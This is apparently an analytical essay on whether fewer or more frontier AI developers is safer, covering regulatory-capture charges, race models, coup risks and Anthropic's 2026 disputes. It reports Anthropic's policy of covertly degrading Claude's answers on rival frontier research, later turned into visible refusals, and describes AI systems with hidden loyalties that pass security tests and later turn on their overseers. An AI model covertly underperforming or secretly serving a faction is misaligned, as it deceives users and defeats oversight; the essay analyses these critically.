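In 2023 critics targeted Big Tech as a whole. Wu, the former Biden adviser, wrote in the New York Times that it "may not be a coincidence" that the largest companies were the strongest advocates of AI regulation. Axios lists Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Hugging Face among the signers of the investors' letter against Biden's reporting rules. Meta also signed, so at least one technology giant opposed the rules. In *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, likewise blamed the giants for attempts to restrict open models.

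Later critics have focused on Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that his approach would leave Anthropic with less competition. But one of the experts quoted against him, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to having 50 different state laws and called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go".

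The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (July 2026) made a fuller version of the charge. In it, the consultant Eric Miller objected to three of Amodei's policies, arguing that safety tests would be too expensive for most open-model developers, that complex compliance rules would defeat "a ten-person start-up", and that export controls would keep advanced chips from China. The first two would be barriers to entry, though the second only if the rules covered start-ups. The third fits the charge poorly, because Miller himself objects that the controls drove China to build up its chip industry, which would increase competition.

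The charge also comes from the left. Writing for Truthout, Scott (2026) compared the open-weights letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 people asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier development. He argues that expensive testing and reporting rules can shut out universities and small developers while the largest firms can afford to comply. Unlike Sacks or Miller, he does not see open weights as a remedy, since Nvidia and the big cloud companies would still own the hardware. In his view, both letters leave corporate ownership intact and give the public no say in whether to build the technology.

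Scott accepts that many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may be sincere, and that the world may need a coordinated slowdown. His criticism is about who would decide when to slow down and who would watch the companies. Safety advocates would find this version of the charge the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on their motives or on a belief that free markets would do better.

### Baker, Sacks and Amodei, August 2026

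*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the best-known exchange, which began on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks cohosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this to mean that Anthropic and the US government would together decide who could use powerful AI. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

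Anthropic's head of communications called the reported remark "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied to the argument about regulation. He did not address the remark directly, as Sacks later pointed out.

On X, Amodei called the choice between regulation that concentrates AI and wide distribution of it "a false choice". He thinks fair institutions can spread power, citing courts, which may seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because more computing power produces better models. In his view, releasing models with open weights helps only somewhat, since whoever has the most chips can still do the most with those models.

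Amodei then claimed that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He gave three examples. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The government tests that Anthropic favours would be stricter for frontier models than for others. Anthropic's preferred version of *Pacing the Frontier* would slow the best models and let other developers catch up.

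Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn quotes him summarising the dispute as one in which Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

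Amodei is more convincing than his critics about small firms, since a ten-person start-up would fall far below a $500 million threshold and be exempt. He is less convincing about companies that might replace Anthropic, because they would lose the exemption just as they became serious rivals. A limit on the best models would let followers catch up with the leaders but make it hard to overtake them. Amodei also supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and those are the models most likely to take Anthropic's customers.

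Sacks's slogan also has a weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their best models, and leaving the two companies unregulated would not make them start. Having no rules would help open-weight developers compete, but it would distribute frontier AI only if those developers caught up.

Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops and still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even if chains find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is a little too generous to Amodei, because hardly anyone would notice if regulation closed two San Francisco restaurants, but losing two frontier labs could halve the number of developers.

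### Whom the capture charge fits

Anthropic is the most plausible bootlegger. It sells closed models, leads the market by revenue and lobbies for rules that would also bind its rivals. Willison notes that it did not sign the open-weights letter and published its own position three days later. None of this shows that Amodei doubts the dangers he describes. A company can believe in a danger and also profit from the remedy, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each influences its lobbying.

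The rest of the industry has often behaved unlike Yandle's bootleggers, who had good reason to want the shops closed. According to Amodei, most AI companies were still trying in early 2026 to override all state regulation, with no federal rules in sight. Encode says industry lobbyists got a requirement for outside audits removed from SB 53, and that this is why Encode fought for one in Illinois. If the leading labs had seen audits mainly as a way to keep out smaller competitors, they would probably have defended the requirement. But Encode does not say which companies lobbied, so Anthropic may have behaved differently from the others.

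The charge fits PauseAI and MIRI very badly, because they have no models to sell and the training limits they propose would end the labs' main business of building stronger models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has not behaved like an ally of the labs either. According to ARI's *In the News*, the group's president co-led an August 2026 letter asking President Trump to investigate OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

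Encode says on its website that it accepts no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. The pledge does not rule out money from investors in those companies, but Encode has directly opposed a lab's commercial interests by campaigning to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control.

The Future of Life Institute is a harder case. Van Beek disclosed that Elon Musk had funded its first research grants and was still an external adviser in March 2025, when Musk was also running a frontier lab. The moratorium Van Beek proposed would have bound Musk's company too, but a lab that is behind can gain from a pause that stops the leaders, so applying the moratorium to every lab does not remove the conflict of interest.

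## The argument that more developers make the race more dangerous

Safety advocates who would accept fewer frontier developers think that rivalry makes developers careless, whatever anyone's motives. Safety work takes time and computing power that a lab could spend on a stronger model, and a lab that gets ahead gains customers, investors and perhaps lasting dominance. No lab can count on its rivals to wait while it runs more tests, so each does less safety work than it would like. Every new rival adds to the pressure.

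Speed also harms safety because safety researchers use today's models to work out how to control the next ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each model before a more capable one replaces it. They then know less about safety at every level of capability, even if no lab cuts its safety budget.

Lack of trust turns this into a collective action problem. In a 2019 passage that Felstead quotes, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield define such a problem as one in which everyone would be better off cooperating, but each party believes it gains by defecting. Fishing crews that share a lake face the same problem. They would all prefer smaller catches to an empty lake, but a crew that holds back alone just leaves more fish for the others. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing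 also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for labs to check whether their rivals are holding back.

All of this could happen with only two labs. To justify having fewer developers, safety advocates also need to show that five would be more dangerous than two.

### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to show with a short mathematical model that more developers make the race more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make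 no difference because those teams never finish their AI.

The risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, it doesn't care which team wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues call public information. The leader has a capability of 0.9, its closest rival has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.3. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth half as much to it, which is worth the same on average. The rival therefore gains nothing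 by lowering its safety level to win. But if the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by lowering its own safety level enough to win.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.6. If capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second-best team. With n teams, that lead averages 1/(n + 1). Two teams have an average lead of 1/3 and a 67% risk of disaster, while five teams have an average lead of 1/6 and an 83% risk.

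The five teams face a collective action problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a payoff formula, under which each team can expect a payoff of 1/30 (a one-in-five chance of winning times a one-in-six chance of success). If all five took full precautions, each could expect 1/5, six times as much, but no team can secure that payoff by being careful on its own.

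The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to some other cases.

| Range of capability | Enmity | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
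| 0 to 5 | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 22% |
| 0 to 5 | 0.5 | Only its own capability | 3% | 1.3% |

A wider range of capability among teams lowers the risk because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Ignorance about capability also lowers the risk, which surprised the authors, and teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is.

The last row is the exception to the rule that more teams make the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks. If skill matters enough, a weak team is unlikely to beat four others, so the extra competitors make a reckless winner less likely.

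The fourth row matters more for policy. Halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, the same reduction as removing three of the teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge. Someone who accepts their model therefore has a reason to want fewer developers, but also a way to reduce the danger without reducing their number.

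### Close rivals and distant ones

One objection is that two evenly matched labs may race harder than ten unequal ones. The model supports this, because with public information only the gap between the top two teams affects the leader's choice of safety level. If enmity is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the leader's safety is 0.02 and disaster is nearly certain. If there are ten teams and the leader still has 0.90 but the runner-up has 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4. More teams increase the average risk only because they make a close second place more likely.

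A rule that drove out the weakest developers would therefore do little to reduce the pressure to race. Anthropic and OpenAI were the closest rivals by revenue in late 2026, and testing costs that eliminated the fifth and sixth labs would hardly affect the pressure those two put on each other. Defenders of the race argument can reply that nobody knows in advance which lab will catch up, so each exit removes a possible challenger. That is true, but it is a much weaker argument for shutting out small developers than the original seemed to be.

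A later paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), models a race in which luck plays a part, so the more capable state doesn't always win. A state that learns it is far ahead or far behind its rival competes less, while one that learns the race is close cuts safety drastically. Overall, learning about a rival makes the race more dangerous only when a small lead is enough to decide it.

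Losing ground can also make a competitor reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind but still capable, and very hostile to the leader, gambles on risky technology because it has no other way to win. If it catches up, the shared danger falls. A laggard that is less hostile, or too weak to have a chance, waits instead, and becomes dangerous if it catches up. Both papers are about two states racing for a military technology, so they apply to companies only by analogy. They still suggest that a regulator who wants a calmer race needs to know how close the developers are to one another and how badly each wants to win, as well as how many there are.

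More developers can also add danger even if they don't race. If each lab independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three labs and 40% with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of those projects could never have paid for a frontier model, so the number that could cause this kind of harm is much smaller.

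### Rivals who can respond to each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. Real labs can watch their competitors and change course, so they can restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

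The firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge or its rival catch up. In between, either racing or pausing can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm may hold back because it knows that its rival would respond to a sprint by sprinting too. That weakens the claim that labs can't slow down unless a government makes them. But the firms in this model know how dangerous the technology is, and a lab that underestimated the danger would presumably race when it should pause.

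Fudenberg and Koh also find that openness makes the race safer, because firms that can hide new capabilities for a while gain more from cheating, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, openness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team uses what it learns to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms choose repeatedly, is probably more realistic, since labs release new systems every few months and watch each other closely. However, it has only two firms and doesn't show whether restraint would last among five.

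### What the 2026 models add about numbers

Two economic models from 2026 vary the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms that share a fixed pool of resources, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

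The race argument offers another explanation for labs' requests for regulation, which critics usually attribute to regulatory capture. A lab may want rules because they would also bind its rivals, allowing it to be as careful as it would like. Such a lab is acting in its own interest, but not by shutting out competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that adding a developer could reduce the danger if it were a publicly funded project that put safety before speed, partly because it would encourage private firms to be more cautious. Extra resources speed up AGI in every case, but when there are few firms, they can also make its arrival safer because the firms spend some of the money on safety.

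Gan (2026) quantifies the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper, labs are passing through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but the danger it adds falls on all the labs. Each lab takes account of only a third of the danger it adds when there are three labs, and only a fifth when there are five, when it also has more rivals to take the prize from.

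| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common limit, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common limit, with no cap on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

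These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits his model to it. If he starts from 25% instead, an uncapped common limit still cuts the risk to about 4%. He also assumes that at any given pace, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the increase from two labs to five comes entirely from their incentives. When he drops that assumption, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with every lab he adds, up to five.

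The comparison between the rows is more useful than the percentages themselves. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while binding all three to a common limit lowers it by 69. On these numbers, the race argument supports a speed limit much more strongly than having fewer labs. But the best limit would nearly stop capability research and make the takeoff last almost six years. If governments would tolerate only a year's delay, a common limit would reduce the risk only slightly more than removing one lab.

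Restraint by a single lab achieves much less. When one of the three slows to the ideal pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can credibly commit to caution, since they expect its competitors to slow down in response. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize, and that rivals may even speed up if the prize is small enough.

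He also finds an exception. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the ideal pace without any rule. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. Publishing a model's weights also doesn't reveal everything about how to build the next one. Still, in his model, private ownership of the results drives the race, and several labs could work at the frontier safely if they shared everything.

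### Evidence from people and companies

There is little direct evidence that competition leads to unsafe development, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) acknowledges. In its experiment, pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But each unsafe choice also added to the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

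Players often chose the unsafe option even when the risk could reach 90%. The two effects that the researchers had registered in advance did not appear. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one, and this held in every version of the analysis. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less robust. It was barely significant in one of the two most detailed analyses and not significant in the other. The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but it can't show whether having more rivals makes the carelessness worse, because every race had two players.

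Races with more players have so far been tested mainly with AI agents. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of the same game in groups of three to five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

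The labs themselves say they feel the pressure. Employees did so in the July 2026 statement, and OpenAI, in its charter, which Felstead quotes, expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI also promises in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, which suggests that the company did not think rivalry was harmless.

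Statements like these are also convenient for the people who make them, since a lab that can't slow down alone can't be blamed for carrying on. Labs' actions are more mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even a lab in a very close race can evidently stop for a while when a risk seems serious enough. Several developers have also voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well these work over time.

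### Whether competition can improve safety

Firms can also compete to be safer. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) argues that if two labs offer equally capable models, a large company will buy the one it considers safer. He suggests that safety concerns have made some executives hesitate to adopt Grok, the model from Musk's company. A dominant firm has less to fear from dissatisfied customers. Western Union, which once controlled the American telegraph, neglected its network and charged 38 cents for a ten-word message when twenty words cost 25 cents in England.

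The argument that customers will reward safer models works best for dangers that customers can see and would suffer from themselves. A bank will avoid a model that leaks account details. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger design a virus, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Frazier concedes that having many labs at the frontier may raise the risk of the worst outcomes, including loss of control and the theft of model weights. He accepts that danger because he thinks the harm from concentration is certain.

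Rivals might also improve safety by exposing each other's failures. They have the expertise to spot a dangerous shortcut and a strong motive to publicise it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes the possibility that a team ignoring safety is found out, in which case nobody adopts its product.

In the experiment with pairs of players, an unsafe choice against a careful opponent earned 2.4 points in a round and a safe one earned 1, according to Pham and colleagues. As a rough guide, if exposure wiped out the 2.4 points, unsafe choices would have to be exposed more than 58% of the time for the safe choice to earn more on average, leaving aside the prize for winning the race. Shortcuts inside a private lab are unlikely to come to light that often. A rule that forced labs to disclose incidents could raise the odds, and it would work better with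 several rivals reading the disclosures than with one.

Economists who study competition have begun to take seriously the dangers it poses in AI. Competition authorities in Britain, France, Japan and Portugal have published reports on the market for large AI models, but Choi, Jeon and Menicucci note in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that none systematically examined how competition affects safety. The authorities may have thought that safety was not their job, or worried more about their countries falling behind.

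Choi and colleagues model two competing firms that can each release their AI now or test it first, and compare the firms' choices with those that would maximise their joint profits. If releasing early wins a large share of the market, both firms may release too soon. This is more likely when they use similar technology, because a firm whose own model is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and so has more to lose by letting the rival go first. Competition can also make firms wait too long, each hoping the other will try the technology on the public first. The analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage, which would not be possible with open weights or an AI that had escaped human control.

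The remedies that Choi and colleagues propose do not change the number of firms. One is to make firms pay for more of the harm they cause. For a single firm, the right amount depends on how the product's benefits are split between the firm and its customers. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm, because it receives a quarter of the benefits. With two firms, policymakers would also have to reduce the advantage of going first, and Choi and colleagues admit that policymakers may have few ways to do that. In such cases, they think direct regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified.

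*The Suicide Region* (2025) puts more weight on liability and argues that the race will stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin. Liability could work for a cyberattack or a faulty medical system, but it is unlikely to work for the catastrophes that most worry safety advocates, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and there may be no court left to enforce a judgment. The firms in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and Gan already lose everything in a disaster, and many race anyway.

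Rules that require more safety effort can also fall short, because labs may respond to the lower danger by racing faster. Gan calculates that if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54% because of this response. Adding a common limit on speed would reduce it to 4%.

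## The argument that fewer developers put too much power in too few hands

A lab could develop advanced AI slowly, keep it fully under control, and still endanger everyone else. If the AI does exactly what its owners tell it, they gain whatever power it has. Better safety research wouldn't remove this danger and might increase it, since people who want to seize power need AI that obeys them. Many people who take catastrophic risk seriously therefore fear concentrated power too. Konwinski, for example, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons and understands the urge to restrict access. But he thinks hardly anyone examines the assumption that a handful of companies should do the restricting.

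### How AI could make coups easier

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so the plot fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove this obstacle, and that a very small group, or even one person, could then take over an established democracy. The paper describes three ways in which AI would help someone stage a coup, and having more developers would affect each of them differently.

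The first is that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which requires several providers to exist. But a leader planning a coup would look for the most obedient supplier, and competition would give that leader more suppliers to choose from. The US government excluded Anthropic as a supplier in early 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The dispute did not involve a coup, but the Pentagon could ignore the refusal more easily because it had other suppliers.

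The second is exclusive access, where senior people in a lab or a government could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. Having more developers would help most here, because rivals with similar systems could notice what was happening and resist. But four labs that are each two years behind the leader would offer little protection. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that labs share their best systems with several outside bodies, which would break the monopoly on access without adding a developer.

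The third is hidden loyalty, where a lab's leaders train AI that secretly serves them. They could, for example, build military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of having done this. An army that buys from one lab then has a 2% chance that all its robots serve a plotter. If it buys equally from five, the chance that at least one supplier is disloyal rises to almost 10%, but a lone plotter would control only a fifth of the robots.

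That example also contains the main objection to having more developers, which is that more people could misuse AI. Each additional lab also has another set of weights that someone could steal. Anthropic estimated in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that a well-resourced state had a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt. If there were ten such labs, a thief could target the one with the worst security.

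Whether five labs are safer than one depends largely on whether AI favours attack or defence. If four labs with equally good AI can defeat a fifth that tries to seize power, the extra labs are worth having. If a single engineered virus or attack on a country's military networks would be enough to seize power, the other four would react too late, and having more labs would mainly increase the number of people who might try it. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between viruses and computer networks.

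A coup attempt might also make it easier for an AI to escape human control. A commenter on the post about *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. People who worry only about loss of control therefore still have a reason to worry about small groups with exclusive access to advanced AI.

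### The first AGI developer as a world government

Forethought, the research group that published the coup paper, has also written about power that extends beyond one country. Its short work-in-progress note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first organisation to build AGI could end up governing the world without intending to.

The argument assumes that alignment works, meaning that developers can make an AI pursue the goals they choose. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over those goals, and so over the behaviour of every AGI the project built. The argument also assumes a large "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing a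 comparable system. It might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

For this to happen, progress would have to be very fast, last a long time, and happen mostly inside the project, with little help from outside suppliers. Forethought thinks the evidence can't rule this out, but also lists less dramatic possibilities, including one in which competitors soon catch up. Having several developers makes catching up more likely only if they have similar capabilities when the intelligence explosion starts. A three-month lead matters little when models improve slowly, but if capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the first lab's models eight times as capable as its nearest rival's, and a third or fourth competitor would make no difference.

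Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to reach this position, because its government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over. If a company did reach it, its AI might obey the chief executive, who would then be close to a dictator. AI that answered to the company's formal governance would be only somewhat better, because the chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. Even if neither happened, the largest shareholders would hold the power.

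Forethought shares these fears but still tentatively favours a single project, run by a coalition of democratic governments. This would spread control among more owners instead of more developers.

### Anthropic's limits on rival research

Anthropic has provided an example of a company deciding who could use its best model to work at the frontier. On June 9, 2026, it released the same model in two forms, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, with more safeguards, for the public. The original system card, a 319-page account of the model's abilities and risks, contained an unusual restriction. Anthropic said it would "limit Claude's effectiveness" when people asked for help developing frontier language models, for example with designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines (quoted in Willison, 2026).

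Users would not know when this was happening. The methods included altering their prompts and adjusting the model itself, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. A researcher could get a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the best the model could do. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. But that share would include requests from the people most likely to build competing models.

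After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. According to the revised system card, whose list of changes is dated June 11, Anthropic's own apps now pass any request of this kind that Fable 5 detects to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up an alternative.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It said it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards, and that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The restriction thus served both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, and the system card does not show which mattered more. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks either motive is legitimate and that the serious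 mistake was hiding it.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Goldman, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Making the refusals visible did not answer this objection. If the aim was to slow AI development overall, it is hard to see why Anthropic's own researchers should have been exempt.

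Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that labs had used safety as hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. This complicates Anthropic's request for antitrust relief, because officials who let rivals coordinate for the sake of safety have to believe that safety is the real reason. Three months before Amodei made the request, Anthropic had given safety as its reason for withholding help from competitors.

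Konwinski makes the more basic complaint that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", which he thinks mattered more than the particular policy. His argument would apply to a wiser restriction too. He contrasts AI with the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open so that nobody needed a company's permission to build on them. His proposed research commons would give scientists an alternative to the labs, but he admits that it could not match the largest labs' budgets. Those labs would probably still decide who could use the best models.

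Ordinary competition may not have protected the researchers either, because a gatekeeper's power depends on how good the next-best model is at the task. On FrontierCode, a difficult programming test, Anthropic reported 29.3% for Fable 5, 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By that measure, a researcher whom Anthropic demoted to its older model would have done even worse by switching to OpenAI. On Terminal-Bench, another programming test, all three models scored within two points of one another, so switching would have made little difference.

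### When the government decides who gets access

Three days after the release, the US government restricted the same models. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

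Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Meanwhile, its rival OpenAI limited the new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, so both companies were letting the government choose their customers.

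Ball also objected to this kind of gatekeeping. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that labs recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. He writes that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". Because delay is so expensive, officials have strong leverage over any lab that needs to release its models quickly, and competition increases that leverage by shortening the time a lab has to earn its money back.

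The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic promised to work with it on how to release current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose them if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The same pressure would have applied to another American lab, but not to developers in other countries or to models whose weights were already public.

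These events support Forethought's view that a company is unlikely to rule the world while its government is watching, since a single letter from the government took Anthropic's most powerful models offline. They also make the government's power look more worrying, because it used that power without explaining why in any detail. Anthropic says it wants officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

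### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its share structure shows how few people can control a frontier developer. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, two special shares carry most of the power. One belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, whatever happens to the founders' other shares. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of the board.

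Public investors share the remaining 49.9% of the votes, but the company warns them that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome. Their votes matter mainly when most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' votes then split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders lose their special share once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

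Unequal voting rights are common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic's version at least divides power between two groups, and the trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. But the trust may be a weaker check than it looks, as Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees, who vote on a few matters, side with them.

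One of the trust's five seats was empty in October, so seven founders and four trustees held the deciding votes. If five labs had the same structure, 55 people would hold those votes instead of 11. That is still very few people to decide for the hundreds of millions who use the models. Forethought makes a similar comparison about governments, where moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude. Going from one lab to five is a gain of less than one order of magnitude.

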